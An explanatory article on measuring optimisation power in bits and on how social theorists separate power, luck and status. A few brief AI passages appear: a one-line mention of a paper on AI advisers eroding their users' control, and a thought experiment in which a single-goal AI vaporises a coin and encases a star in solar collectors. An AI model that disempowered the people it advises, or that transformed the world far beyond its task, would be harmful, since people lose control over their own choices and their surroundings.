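# Optimisation power: how it is defined and inferred from outcomes, and how it relates to status and power

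## Outcomes, preferences, bits, power and status

Optimisation power is an agent's capacity to steer outcomes towards what it prefers. An agent here is anything that acts on preferences, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a machine. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, proposed measuring this capacity in bits, based on how improbable such a good result would have been if nobody were steering. It was further proposed in 2010 that a person's social status is a general-purpose form of the same capacity. Social theorists had long argued about what power is and how to tell it from luck.

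These discussions all concern what we can infer about someone who gets a result that was both unlikely and wanted. The result might show skill, money or a well-placed friend, or it might show nothing about them. Writers answer with the same few terms but define some of them differently, especially "power".

### Eight outcomes

A housing office has eight vacant flats and eight applicants, and it assigns the flats by drawing lots. Ana, one of the applicants, has visited all the flats and strongly prefers some to others. She later moves into her second favourite.

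An *outcome* is one of the possible states of the world being compared. Ana's case has eight, one for each flat she could get. These outcomes leave out almost everything else about the world, including who gets the other seven flats. Somebody has to decide which outcomes to list, and a different list may produce different numbers.

A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worse to better for a given agent, without specifying how much better one is than another. The programmer and researcher Alex Altair sets out the formal conditions in his draft *Introduction to optimization* (2023). The ordering must cover every pair of outcomes, because otherwise we couldn't tell whether to credit a process for reaching one rather than the other. It must also be consistent, so if Ana prefers the garden flat to the attic and the attic to the basement, she also prefers the garden flat to the basement.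 The ordering can rank two outcomes as equal.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, and the gaps between the numbers matter. Suppose Ana's favourite flat is worth 100 to her, her second favourite 90 and her least favourite 0. She can choose either the second flat for certain or a coin toss between the best and the worst. The toss is worth 50 on average, so she should take the certain flat. If the second flat were worth only 20 to her, she should take the toss. Her ordering is the same in both cases, so an ordering alone cannot determine which gamble she should choose. According to expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents as the orthodox account of choice under uncertainty, an agent should prefer the option with the greatest expected value, as judged by the agent. The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary,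 as they are for temperature, so doubling all of Ana's numbers or adding 50 to each would not change her choices.

The *baseline distribution* gives the probabilities the outcomes would have if the agent were absent or took some default action. For a thermostat, the natural baseline is the range of temperatures the room might have without it, and how likely each would be. Absence makes little sense as a baseline for Ana, because without her there would be nobody to house. Her default action is to put her name in the draw and wait, which gives each flat a probability of 1/8.

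The score then comes from one question: on the baseline, how probable was a result this good or better? Two of the eight flats qualify, Ana's favourite and the one she got, so the answer is 2/8, or 1/4. A *bit* is a halving of probability. It takes two halvings to get from 1 to 1/4, and so Ana's result scores 2 bits. In general, for an outcome *x*,

optimisation power of *x* = log₂ ( 1 / baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as *x* ).

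The words "or better" make the measure depend on Ana's preferences, because it adds up the probability of every outcome at least as good as the one she got. The probability of that outcome alone cannot distinguish a good result from a bad one, since every flat had the same 1/8 chance, including the one she dreaded.

| Ana's ranking of the flat she gets | Baseline probability of this good or better | Score in bits |
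|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/8 | 3 |
| 2nd | 2/8 | 2 |
| 3rd | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| 4th | 4/8 | 1 |
| 5th | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| 6th | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| 7th | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 8th | 8/8 | 0 |

These figures depend only on how Ana ranks the flats. Her second choice scores 2 bits whether she can barely tell it from her first or will regret missing the first for years.

Small scores can arise by chance. An applicant who only waits will score about 1.09 bits on average over the eight possible draws. Altair similarly observes in a note that a state picked at random has an even chance of landing in the upper half of the ordering, so in some sense the default amount of optimisation is one bit.

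Ties between outcomes lower their scores. In Altair's example, someone tosses a coin three times and wants as many heads as possible. There are again eight equally likely outcomes, but they fall into only four ranks. Three heads score 3 bits. Two heads score 1 bit, because four of the eight sequences contain at least two heads. One head scores 0.19 bits.

The baseline is the hardest part to choose. Suppose the housing office normally keeps its best flats for families, so that a single applicant has one chance in sixteen of getting either of Ana's two favourites. Her move into the same flat would now score 4 bits. Altair gives the example of space probes that land on a planet under thick cloud, roll a long way from where they touch down and end up in clusters. This would surprise an observer who expected them to stay put, but not one who knew that the ground was full of craters. He accepts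 that there is not always a clear, objective way to choose the baseline, and that the more an observer assumes about a system, the less surprising its results will be.

The probes also show that the calculation doesn't require whatever steers the outcome to have a mind. An *optimiser* is any process that moves outcomes up an ordering, so a crater qualifies if lower positions count as better. For this reason Altair avoids the phrase "preference ordering", which to him implies an agent that holds the preference. In the discussion under *Optimization*, another of his 2008 essays, Yudkowsky had already explained that he wrote of "optimization processes" partly to include natural selection, which has no mind.

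### Why a logarithm

One could simply report that Ana had a one-in-four result. Taking the logarithm changes the arithmetic, but it adds no information and keeps the same ranking of results by improbability.

The practice comes from communication engineering. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, needed to measure the information in a message picked from a set of possible messages. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), he gave three reasons for using a logarithm. It suits engineering, because adding one relay to a circuit doubles the number of possible states and so adds 1 to the base-2 logarithm of that number. It matches the intuition that two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one. It also makes the mathematics easier. J. W. Tukey suggested the unit's name, "bit", which is short for "binary digit".

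The reasoning about punched cards also applies to improbable results. Suppose Ana enters a second, unrelated draw for eight jobs and again gets her second choice. The chance of doing at least that well in both draws is 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16, which is 4 bits: 2 for the flat and 2 for the job. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so their bits can be added to keep a running total.

Statisticians also use this conversion. A P-value is the probability, if a hypothesis and its background assumptions were true, of a test result at least as extreme as the one observed, so it has the same form as "this good or better". Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, recommend converting P-values into bits because people can compare bits with coin tosses. A result of *s* bits is as surprising as *s* heads in a row from a fair coin. The usual threshold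 for statistical significance, 0.05, is 4.3 bits, hardly more than four heads. Ana's flat is 2 bits, or two heads, which would be weak evidence that a coin was unfair.

Their paper also shows that the ordinary probability scale crowds very improbable results together. The drop from 0.9999 to 0.90 is the same size as the drop from 0.10 to 0.0001, but in bits the first is about 0.15 and the second about 10. Anyone interested in very improbable results needs a scale that spreads them out, as bits do. A one-in-a-million result is about 20 bits.

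### Three meanings of "power"

In "optimisation power", the word "power" often means the number of bits scored by one result, as shown in the table. Ana's score is 2 bits. This number compares what happened with a baseline, so it would be 2 even if she had done nothing all week and the draw had happened to favour her.

Power can also mean the ability to bring something about if one chose to, whether or not one ever does. Philosophers often approach abilities through dispositions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities starts with two examples, fragility and solubility. A glass can be fragile for years without breaking. Similarly, suppose the clerk who runs the draw is Ana's cousin and would give her any flat she named. She is too proud to ask, and the draw gives her the worst of the eight. She scores 0 bits, although she could have scored 3 by asking for the best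 flat.

*Luck* is getting a preferred outcome that would have happened without the agent's action. If a fair draw puts Ana in her second favourite flat, that is luck, but it scores the same 2 bits as getting the flat by talking to her cousin. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a paper on how an AI adviser can erode the control of the person it advises, therefore makes "steering not luck" a requirement for any measure of power. Its example is a state in which the agent receives plenty of reward regardless of what it does, and so is not steering.

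Power can also mean control over other people. If Ana speaks to her cousin and he sets the draw aside for her, she has exercised power over him. Such control is distinct from the ability to get what one wants. A sergeant may be able to march forty men wherever he likes but be unable to get himself posted home, while a hermit can build himself a sound hut without controlling anyone.

Theorists usually call the ability "power to" and the control "power over". On the common view, "power to" describes a disposition of the agent and "power over" a relation between people. Pansardi (2012), in *Power to and power over*, argues that they are two aspects of a single concept of social power, because "power to" refers to social relations as well. Ana's case fits this view, since her ability to get a good flat consists entirely in her cousin's readiness to do as she asks. The hermit's hut is harder to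 fit in, though it is not obvious that anyone would call it *social* power.

### Two meanings of "status"

Status is a person's standing in a group, and people commonly use the word for two things that usually go together. One is the respect a person receives, such as being given the good chair or having people laugh at their jokes. The other is a person's influence over what the group does.

Respect and power don't always go together. In Ana's new building, everybody stands up when the oldest tenant, who founded the tenants' association, comes in, but nobody has followed his advice in years. Nobody stands up for the treasurer, whom people find tiresome and avoid, but she decides whose repairs come first. Neighbours who agree on every fact about the two could still disagree about which of them has the higher status.

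Writers on status divide in the same way, often without saying so. A Macmillan textbook on communication treats status as something that can lead to influence. It explains that group members who seem to have higher status can gain influence even without formal power. For example, popular pupils at a high school may have more effect on school events than the elected student council. *The Economics of Social Status*, an essay on the blog Melting Asphalt, instead treats status as a summary of influence. Someone's status is roughly the sum or average of how much influence they have over each other person. The essay also considers giving more weight to influence over high-status people, and it notes that some influence acts on a whole group at once and does not break down into pairs.

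Writers disagree about whether status is a kind of optimisation power, and the answer depends on whether they mean influence or respect by "status". A writer who means influence can naturally describe status as a capacity for getting results through other people. "High-status people have influence" is then true by definition, but if status means respect, it is a claim about how groups behave and needs evidence.

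*Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (2020) describes a family of theories in which people gain rank through either dominance or prestige. *Dominance* is rank taken by threat or force, and according to these theories it has the same origin as the dominance hierarchies of other primates. *Prestige* is rank that others give freely to someone for valued skill or knowledge. Both can bring influence, so the distinction between dominance and prestige is not the same as the one between influence and respect.

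A person can also use either sort of standing for *power conversion*, the exchange of one form of advantage, such as trust, money or office, for another. If Ana spends two winters helping her neighbours with their forms, they may come to trust her enough to elect her treasurer. As treasurer, she would hear early about the next vacant flat, which might be the one she originally wanted.

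## Power and luck in social theory before 2008

Sociologists and political scientists tried to infer power from outcomes long before anyone scored outcomes in bits, and they faced Ana's problem on a larger scale. A senator may always vote with the winning side, and investors may benefit from one law after another, but neither fact shows that they caused those results.

### Weber on power and honour

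The German sociologist Max Weber gave a classic definition of power in *Class, Status, Party*. He took it to be the chance that a person or group will realise their own will in a shared activity, even if others taking part resist. He probably wrote the chapter before the First World War, and it appeared in 1921, according to the summary of a later translation, *The distribution of power within the community* (2010). In another definition, which the paper *Power, Soft or Deep?* quotes, Weber added that power exists "regardless of the basis on which this probability rests", so it counts as power whether people obey out of fear, habit or respect.

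Weber's words about resistance partly separate power from luck. If Ana gets her flat only because nobody else wanted it, she has not shown that she could have got it against a rival. Weber requires only that she would have had a chance of prevailing against a rival, whether or not one appeared.

Power may work by preventing resistance from forming. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, point out that powerful people can shape what others believe, control which questions come up and make it harder to oppose them, all before any open conflict. American workers, for example, may never try to form a union, because the law does little to stop their employer from firing them for it. An observer would see no conflict. Weber's definition can still cover this case, since the employer would probably have won a conflict, but the observer has to estimate that outcome instead of seeing who won.

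Weber also distinguished power from social honour. He saw classes, status groups and parties as ways in which power is distributed within a community. A class consists of people with similar chances in the market because of what they own or the work they can sell. Members of a status group share a level of honour and usually a style of life, and tend to mix with and marry one another. Parties are organisations that people form to achieve certain ends, according to the course notes for the University of Regina's *Sociology 250*.

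Weber gave the American political boss and the big speculator as examples of powerful men who deliberately give up honour. He thought that money alone does not reliably earn honour, although in the long run property does so with extraordinary regularity. He cited a report that in some small Swiss cities, which had no formal ranks, only families in about the same tax class danced together. He also thought that honour can be the basis of political or economic power, and very frequently had been. He therefore used "status" to mean respect, which he thought leads to power in some societies but not in others.

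### Dahl's difference between two probabilities

The American political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), wanted a definition precise enough to rank people by. He began with two men giving orders to drivers. One stands on a street corner and commands everybody to keep to the right. They all do, but he would seem mad if he claimed to have made them do it. The other is a policeman at a junction where most traffic goes straight ahead, and he sends it left or right. Dahl concluded that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He measured the amount of power as

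*M* = P(B does *x* if A acts) − P(B does *x* if A does not act).

Suppose a student called Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it and the chance stays the same, *M* is 0, and Dahl has no power over Jones by this means. If Dahl threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in 100, *M* is 0.98. Dahl's right to fail Jones is the *base* of his power, and the threat is the *means*. The base has no effect until somebody uses it, and in Dahl's view comparing two people's bases is not enough to compare their power.

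Dahl's second probability plays much the same role as a baseline distribution, though he wrote half a century before Yudkowsky and the comparison is not his own. Dahl subtracts one probability from the other, so a televised appeal by the President has an *M* of 0.3 whether it raises the chance of a tax increase from 0.1 to 0.4 or from 0.5 to 0.8. If the President wants the increase and gets it, the result scores 3.3 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second. *M* also describes how acting changes the chances, however things turn out, whereas a score in bits describes one result.

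*M* does not depend on what A wants. If a son always goes swimming when his father asks him to stay at home and mow the lawn, but would otherwise have stayed at home, *M* is −1. Dahl called this negative power and admitted that it was a curious kind of power.

Dahl doubted that measurements of power from very different situations belong on one scale. He could get ten students to sit an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could keep about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought any answer to whether he or the police had more power would be arbitrary.

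Dahl had more trouble with historical records. He and two colleagues had ranked 34 United States senators by their influence over foreign policy and over taxes, using votes from 1946 to 1954. Nobody had systematically recorded what each senator did before a vote, so they inferred this from the vote itself. Dahl then imagined a senator who takes no position beforehand, guesses which side will win and votes with it. If he always guessed correctly, he would rank at the top, although the Senate has power over him and he has none over the Senate. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. He found no fault in his definition of power, because anyone who had watched the senator before the vote would count him as having done nothing. But he suspected that such observations hardly exist even for the Senate, whose work is unusually visible.

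### Costs and preferences

Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining games*, argued that an adequate measure of power must also include the opportunity costs to A of acquiring or using the power and to B of refusing. He called B's cost the strength of A's power. If Dahl would have to spend a week defending the failing grade before a committee, the cost of his power over Jones is high. That power is also strong if Jones needs the course to graduate, because refusing would then mean not graduating. Harsanyi used game theory to develop a different measure of strength for cases in which each side can put pressure on the other.

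One can agree that costs matter without including them in the amount of power. Two employers who each raise the chance of compliance from 0.01 to 0.99 have had the same effect, even if one spent far more to do it. If effect and cost were combined into a single number, a reader couldn't tell which of the two had changed. Harsanyi's argument is compatible with reporting them separately.

The political scientist Jack Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, made the more basic objection that Dahl's conditions for power, which include an action by A and a demonstrable connection between A and B, exclude influence through anticipated reactions. Suppose a town council drops its plan for a road because it expects the local mill owner to object. The mill owner's wishes decided the matter, even though he did nothing and may never have heard of the plan.

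In his 1975 book *The Descriptive Analysis of Power*, Nagel defined power as an actual or potential causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. Under this definition, the mill owner has power because the council would have gone ahead with the road if it had expected him to like it. Dahl's chameleon has none, because his vote follows the outcome without causing it. A score in bits, by contrast, does not require the agent's preferences to have caused anything.

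However, other people can influence a person's preferences. Lukes and Haglund cite Thomas Frank's account of politics in Kansas, according to which Republicans often presented the repeal of the estate tax as a help to small farmers, although the very rich stood to gain by far the most. If farmers backed the repeal for that reason and helped to bring it about, their preferences caused the outcome, so they had power by Nagel's definition. This seems to leave out the persuaders, but a defender of Nagel can fairly answer that the persuaders' preferences also caused the outcome, by influencing the farmers', so both groups had power. Finding one preference behind an outcome is therefore no reason to stop looking for others.

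### Three voters

The British political theorist Brian Barry wrote an article in 1980 entitled "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?" A small vote illustrates his terms. Suppose a committee of three, including Ana, decides on repairs for the tenants' association by majority vote. Each member is equally likely to be for or against any repair, independently of the others, and votes accordingly.

Half the time the other two disagree, and Ana's vote decides the result. The rest of the time they agree, so her vote changes nothing, but she happens to be on their side in half of those cases. She therefore gets the result she voted for 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 of the time, while her vote changes the result 1/2 of the time. A neighbour who has opinions about repairs but no vote gets his way 1/2 of the time.

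Barry defined *success* as the probability of getting what you want if you try, *luck* as the probability of getting it without trying, and *decisiveness* as how much trying increases that probability. If Ana stays at home and the others toss a coin to break ties, she still gets her way half the time. Her success of 3/4 is therefore made up of 1/2 luck and 1/4 decisiveness.

Later writers on voting kept the equation "success = decisiveness + luck" but changed what the words meant, as van den Brink and Steffen (2012) show in *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction*. In *Success versus decisiveness* (2004), for example, a voter who gets the result she voted for is decisive if her vote was crucial to it and lucky if her vote was not.

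| | Luck | Decisiveness | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, on Barry's definitions | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Ana, on the later definitions | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Neighbour without a vote, on either | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The two rows for Ana differ because her colleagues sometimes disagree. Her vote then decides the outcome, but the coin would have given the result she wanted in half of these cases anyway, and Barry counts that half as luck.

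Barry's figures also depend on what would happen if Ana didn't vote. Suppose a tie means no repair. When Ana opposes a repair, she gets her way 3/4 of the time whether she votes or stays at home, so her decisiveness is 0. When she wants one, voting raises her chances from 1/4 to 3/4, so her decisiveness is 1/2. Her average decisiveness is still 1/4, but all of it comes from the occasions when she wants a repair.

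Scores in bits show even less about a single vote. If Ana had an even chance of getting her way without voting, she scores 1 bit for getting it, whether she cast the deciding vote or the others already agreed with her. The neighbour also scores 1 bit for getting his way. Their scores differ only when averaged over many votes, to 0.75 bits for Ana and 0.5 for him. This calculation applies Yudkowsky's later measure to the voting example, and neither Barry nor the voting theorists made it.

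On the later definitions, success and decisiveness obey a simple formula, which explains why some theorists thought they were practically the same thing:

2 × success = 1 + decisiveness.

Ana's decisiveness of 1/2 gives a success of 3/4, and the neighbour's 0 gives 1/2. But *Success versus decisiveness* proves that the formula holds for every voting rule only if all patterns of votes are equally likely. If three friends always vote the same way, each succeeds every time and none is ever decisive, yet the formula would put their success at 1/2. Inferring influence from their perfect record would be a serious mistake.

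Van den Brink and Steffen also separate success, where the result matches what a person did, from satisfaction, where it matches what she wanted. In an example from Matthew Braham, a man who would like to be rich is lying on a beach when a seagull drops a diamond in his lap. He is satisfied but has not succeeded, because he attempted nothing. A person can also succeed without being satisfied. If Ana becomes a chameleon, voting with the other two whenever she hears that they agree, she will always be on the winning side but will still get what she wants only 3/4 of the time.

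### Can luck be systematic?

Barry thought power was more than decisiveness, and held that an actor has more of it the more opposition he can overcome. Ana can prevail over one colleague if the other supports her, but never over both. A chairman whose vote counted three times could prevail over both, so he would be more powerful. Agreeing with strong friends adds to an actor's luck but not to his power. In an example from Lukes and Haglund, if Mexico's interests coincide more closely than Costa Rica's with those of the United States, Mexico is luckier but no more powerful.

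The political scientist Keith Dowding developed this into a general account, in which an actor's luck and decisiveness vary with other people's preferences while the actor's power stays the same. Ana, for example, has one vote in three however her two colleagues vote, but she will settle every question if they always vote against each other and none if they always agree.

Dowding also argued that some groups are *systematically* lucky, meaning that the way society works gets them what they want without their having to act. His main example was capitalists. Governments that face elections and think in the short term avoid harming business, so owners get favourable policies without asking for them. He proposed distinguishing this luck from power by whether people can respond when someone challenges their interests, which merely lucky people cannot do. He also warned against assuming that if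 some people are powerless, others must be stopping them, since a large group may fail simply because its members cannot organise.

Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists constrain politicians just by running their businesses, since a government's electoral prospects depend heavily on how capitalists behave. They add that chance alone cannot plausibly explain a match between interests and outcomes that lasts for decades, and that the Scandinavian countries distribute income quite differently because of political choices. In their view, calling the beneficiaries lucky treats these choices as if they were not political.

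The point about chance only partly applies to Dowding, who said that by "luck" he meant something closer to fortune or destiny. He also defended the idea against Barry in *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck* (2003). The point about ordinary business is harder to answer. If "not trying" means that owners carry on investing as usual, their good results count as luck. If it means that they do nothing at all, the same results depend on what they do and look much more like power. The dispute therefore depends partly on which baseline is used, although neither side puts it in those terms.

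### Ability, exercise and resources

Dowding treated power as a disposition, and the philosopher Peter Morriss had argued in 1987 that power is an ability. Van den Brink and Steffen adopt this view and add that the ability must hold against some resistance from others. A person can therefore have power without using it, and it would be a mistake to call Ana powerless because she was too proud to ask her cousin for a flat.

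Critics can reply that we observe only what people do, not their abilities. Dahl had already written a dialogue in which a strict "operationalist" proposes dropping the general concept of power and keeping only what researchers can measure. The other speaker answers that the concept is still useful as a standard, because it shows how each practical measure falls short. Morriss can give the same answer. His argument is a stronger objection to the ranking of senators, which relied on votes they had cast, than to *M* itself, since a threat that Dahl never makes still has some probability of working. By Morriss's argument, a score in bits could at best be evidence of an ability, although he wrote two decades too early to discuss such scores. Later formal measures are meant to quantify the ability directly.

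The other mistake, which Morriss and the philosopher Anthony Kenny called the vehicle fallacy, is to equate power with the resources behind it. If the office really assigns a flat by lot, a millionaire is no more likely than Ana to get it. His money is a resource in both the draw and the property market, but it enables him to get a flat only in the market.

Dowding, who based his own account on resources, answers that there is no fallacy if we measure resources in relation to other people's. The power of money depends on how much everybody else has and on what they are likely to do with it. This answer works well where people bargain or bid against each other, because much of their ability then comes from having more than the rest. It helps less with the draw, where the rules matter more than anyone's wealth. A researcher would need to know whether the clerk takes bribes before inferring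 power over the draw from wealth.

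## 2008: measuring optimisation power in bits

Theorists of social power asked what a person did, or could have done, to bring about a result, whereas Yudkowsky's measure scores only the result. He sketched it in September 2008 in *Optimization*, where converting the result's improbability into bits was optional. A month later, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, he made bits the standard form.

### The calculation

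In its simplest version, the calculation just counts outcomes. If *K* of *N* outcomes are at least as good as the outcome *x* that occurred,

OP(*x*) = −log₂ ( *K* / *N* ).

Minus the logarithm of a fraction is the same as the logarithm of its reciprocal, so Ana's second-favourite flat still scores 2 bits.

Counting treats all outcomes as equally likely. But Yudkowsky also described the score as the improbability of the result "in the absence of optimization", and on that reading the outcomes may have unequal probabilities. If *p*(*y*) is the baseline probability of outcome *y*, then

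OP(*x*) = −log₂ Σ *p*(*y*), summed over every *y* at least as good as *x*.

The two formulas agree when the draw is fair. If the office favours families, counting still gives Ana 2 bits, while using the probabilities, as Altair's draft does, gives her 4.

Some outcomes vary continuously, such as the point where a dart lands. The sum then becomes an integral:

OP(*x*) = −log₂ ∫ *p*(*y*) d*y*, taken over every *y* at least as good as *x*.

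Suppose a blindfolded player is equally likely to hit any point on a round board 20 cm in radius, and wants to land as near the centre as possible. Only 1/16 of the board lies within 5 cm of the centre, so a dart that lands 5 cm away scores 4 bits. A dart 2.5 cm away scores 6 bits, and each further halving of the distance adds 2 more. A dart exactly on the centre would score infinitely many bits, because a point has no area. Altair accepted a similar consequence in the discussion under his draft, since hitting one exact point would be infinitely surprising.

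These formulas score a single outcome, but an action can usually lead to several. We can score the action by averaging over them, weighting each outcome by its probability if the agent takes action *a*:

OP(*a*) = Σ *p*(*x* | *a*) × OP(*x*).

Suppose Ana asks her cousin for the best flat, and he is equally likely to agree or to leave her in the fair draw. Getting the best flat scores 3 bits and the draw averages 1.09, so asking averages about 2.04 bits, while waiting for the draw averages 1.09. The difference of 0.96 bits measures Ana's contribution better than the 2.04, which includes the luck she could expect from the draw anyway.

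The average still uses only the order in which Ana ranks the flats, so it can give the worse option a higher score. A coin toss between her best and worst flats averages 1.5 bits, while her second favourite scores 2 bits. The second favourite scores higher even if she values it so little that she should take the toss.

### The switch and the photon

Yudkowsky called the score the *negentropy*, or negative entropy, of a system relative to a preference ordering. Entropy measures uncertainty about which state a system is in, and for *N* equally likely states it is log₂ *N* bits. Before the draw, Ana could end up in any of eight flats, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. Someone who hears only that she got one of her two favourites has 1 bit left, so the uncertainty has fallen by 2 bits, the same as her score. If the baseline probabilities are unequal, the fall in entropy and the score can differ,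 and "surprisal", which Altair also uses, is then the more accurate name.

To connect this with physics, Yudkowsky imagined a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Nobody knows whether it is set to 1 or 0, and an operation forces it to 1, which saves the world. If both settings were equally likely, this counts as 1 bit of optimisation. The switch has also lost one bit of physical entropy, because it had two possible states and now has one. Total entropy cannot fall under the second law of thermodynamics, so at least one bit must go elsewhere, for example into a photon of waste heat that escapes into space.

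Total physical entropy is therefore no lower than before. But people care about the switch and not the photon, so relative to their preferences the world has become more ordered. Yudkowsky thought that much of life consists of moving disorder out of the things we care about and into things we don't. This works only because our preferences ignore most of the world. If we cared about every photon as much as the switch, he argued, the second law would make optimisation impossible.

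A commenter asked whether a different mind might notice only the photon and conclude that a photon maximiser had accidentally hit the switch. The formula doesn't rule this out, because it gives a score for any ordering we supply. Inferring which ordering the operator actually had is a separate problem.

### Plans and devices

A good plan can turn out badly, so Yudkowsky suggested a separate way to score plans. Given a utility function and probabilities for each plan's consequences, we work out the expected utility of every possible plan and find what share of them do at least as well as the chosen one. If Ana picks the best of sixteen plans, her plan scores 4 bits, even if bad luck then puts her in her least favourite flat and the outcome scores 0.

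The scorer has to supply the probabilities, and the planner may know more than the scorer. Yudkowsky warned in *Optimization* that the scorer will then underestimate the planner. The main sign of this would be plans that, on average, keep turning out better than the scorer expected.

He also applied the idea to useful objects. A Toyota Corolla contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of the ways to arrange them would give a car. Even among running vehicles made of the same atoms, most would serve a driver less well. For instance, shuffling the parts of the air conditioner gives thousands of cars without working air conditioning. The Corolla is optimised but not optimal, since some possible cars are faster, safer and more economical. Its score would be far higher measured against all arrangements of its atoms than against all running vehicles, so the score means little unless we know which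 set of alternatives was used.

Altair's basic measure gives a state no credit for being likely to lead to a better one. In his example, a rocket is meant to bring samples back to Earth from another planet. By the criterion "safely on Earth", samples waiting in a working rocket are no more optimised than samples that have blown up after launch. He accepts that one could also calculate how likely a state is to lead to a better one, but only after ranking the states themselves. Both scores can be used, but adding the rocket's bits to those of the delivered samples would count one achievement twice.

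### Adding bits together

Suppose a machine has ten two-way switches, each with one correct setting. Someone who sets them at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. Setting them all correctly therefore scores 10 bits, 1 for each switch, and these add up as the bits for Ana's flat and job did.

Adding the bits is less straightforward when the result is imperfect. If nine switches are right and one is wrong, the score depends on how the agent's preferences about the individual switches combine.

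| What the agent wants | Baseline probability of doing at least as well | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Each switch right, as ten separate problems | 1/512 | 9 |
| As many switches right as possible | 11/1,024 | 6.54 |
| All ten right, with anything less equally bad | 1 | 0 |

The eleven arrangements in the middle row are the ten with exactly one switch wrong and the one with none wrong. Altair's coin tosses behaved in the same way, with two heads out of three scoring only 1 bit. Scores for different problems add up exactly if we keep the problems separate. Their sum can exceed the score for the whole if the agent has a single overall ordering, in which success on one problem may make up for failure on another, or one failure may ruin the whole outcome.

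Another difficulty is that repeating a task raises the score. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described a simplified Rubik's cube with eight possible states and a machine that always leaves it in the best one. One run scores 3 bits and two runs score 6, but it seems odd to call the machine more powerful because it solved the same puzzle twice.

The extra 3 bits count only if someone scrambled the puzzle between runs. If it was still solved, the baseline already included the solution, so the machine's second run scores nothing. If someone did scramble it, the machine has solved it twice, and the total measures how much work the machine has done rather than how capable it is.

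The commenter proposed calling this total the optimisation *pressure* exerted, and using *power* for the expected score of a run. Suppose a less reliable machine leaves the puzzle in its second-best state twice and its best state once. Its scores are 2, 2 and 3, an average of 2.33 bits. But if in the long run it would reach the best state 9,999 times in 10,000, its power is almost exactly 3 bits, and the three runs were unlucky. The expected score is the same average we used for an action. It is closer than the total to power as an ability, although it describes what the machine tends to do, not everything it could do.

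Dovetail, a group that works on the mathematical theory of agents, uses the term differently again. Its wiki page, also called *Optimization*, defines optimisation power as optimisation per unit of time, just as physicists define power as energy per unit of time. A machine that solves one freshly scrambled puzzle a minute then has a power of 3 bits per minute, however long it runs. A slower but equally reliable machine has less power by this definition and the same power by the commenter's. The page says that the terminology has not settled.

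### Easy tasks with high scores

A commenter, Toby, asked Yudkowsky to compare two tasks. In the first, a program must output 10 million binary digits with no two adjacent digits different. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the program must output 10 million digits that make a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file. Many more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits. Yet the song is much harder to make than the constant string, which takes only a few lines of code.

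The two scores are also closer than one might expect, with the easier task scoring higher. Toby supposed that there were millions of times more acceptable songs than constant strings, but making the target a million times larger lowers the score by only 20 bits. Even if a million of the digits could take any value without spoiling the song, it would still score about 9 million bits.

Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin does not land heads on its next toss. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a shell of solar collectors around a star to power an endless search for any sign that the coin survived. It scores about 1 bit, because the coin already had a roughly even chance of not landing heads. Averaging over outcomes barely changes this. An action that prevents heads with probability *q* averages *q* bits, so raising *q* from 99% to 99.9999% adds only 0.01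 bits.

The coin example shows that an agent's preferences limit its score. No outcome can score higher than those in the agent's top rank, which here has a baseline probability of about a half. The AI has transformed its surroundings, but nearly all of the change is in things it doesn't rank, like the photon of waste heat. Predicting how much an agent will alter the world therefore requires some other measure.

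Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked on defining machine intelligence, had already made the general objection in the discussion under *Optimization*. A tiny target in a huge space is easy to find if the whole space slopes smoothly towards it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure or misleading structure. Phil Goetz added the example of finding the point nearest to the origin. Widening the space or adding dimensions can make that target as improbable as we like without making the problem any harder.

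One reader suggested expressing hard spaces in terms of easy ones before comparing the targets. Legg answered that this conversion could list all the points from best to worst. Finding the best point would then be trivial only because making the list would already have solved the problem.

### Difficulty, impressiveness and effort

Yudkowsky replied that the difficulty of a problem (the mental effort it seems to require), the optimisation power exerted in solving it, and the intelligence used are three different things. The constant string seems easy to Toby because he immediately sees a short program that prints it, doing the inventive part of the work without noticing. If all he could do was submit random strings to a black box that accepted or rejected them, the constant string would be harder to find than a song.

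Yudkowsky made a similar point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its programmers made a limited effort once and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button, but the computer still had to find good moves in every game. Yudkowsky thought Kasparov should be compared with Deep Blue rather than with its programmers.

He used "impressiveness" for the credit people give to a solution, and thought it less basic than optimisation power because it depends on who is judging. A solution that is obvious to a person may be very hard for a chimpanzee to find. People treat obvious solutions as if they had a high baseline probability, so these solutions don't surprise them.

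This can change a score enormously. Suppose a program 200 binary digits long prints the constant string. Choosing a program's digits at random would produce it with a probability of 1 in 2²⁰⁰, so the string scores at most 200 bits on that baseline, compared with 9,999,999 on the original one. Yudkowsky allowed that one could replace the equal probabilities, but objected that whoever chose the replacement would bring their own intelligence into the problem.

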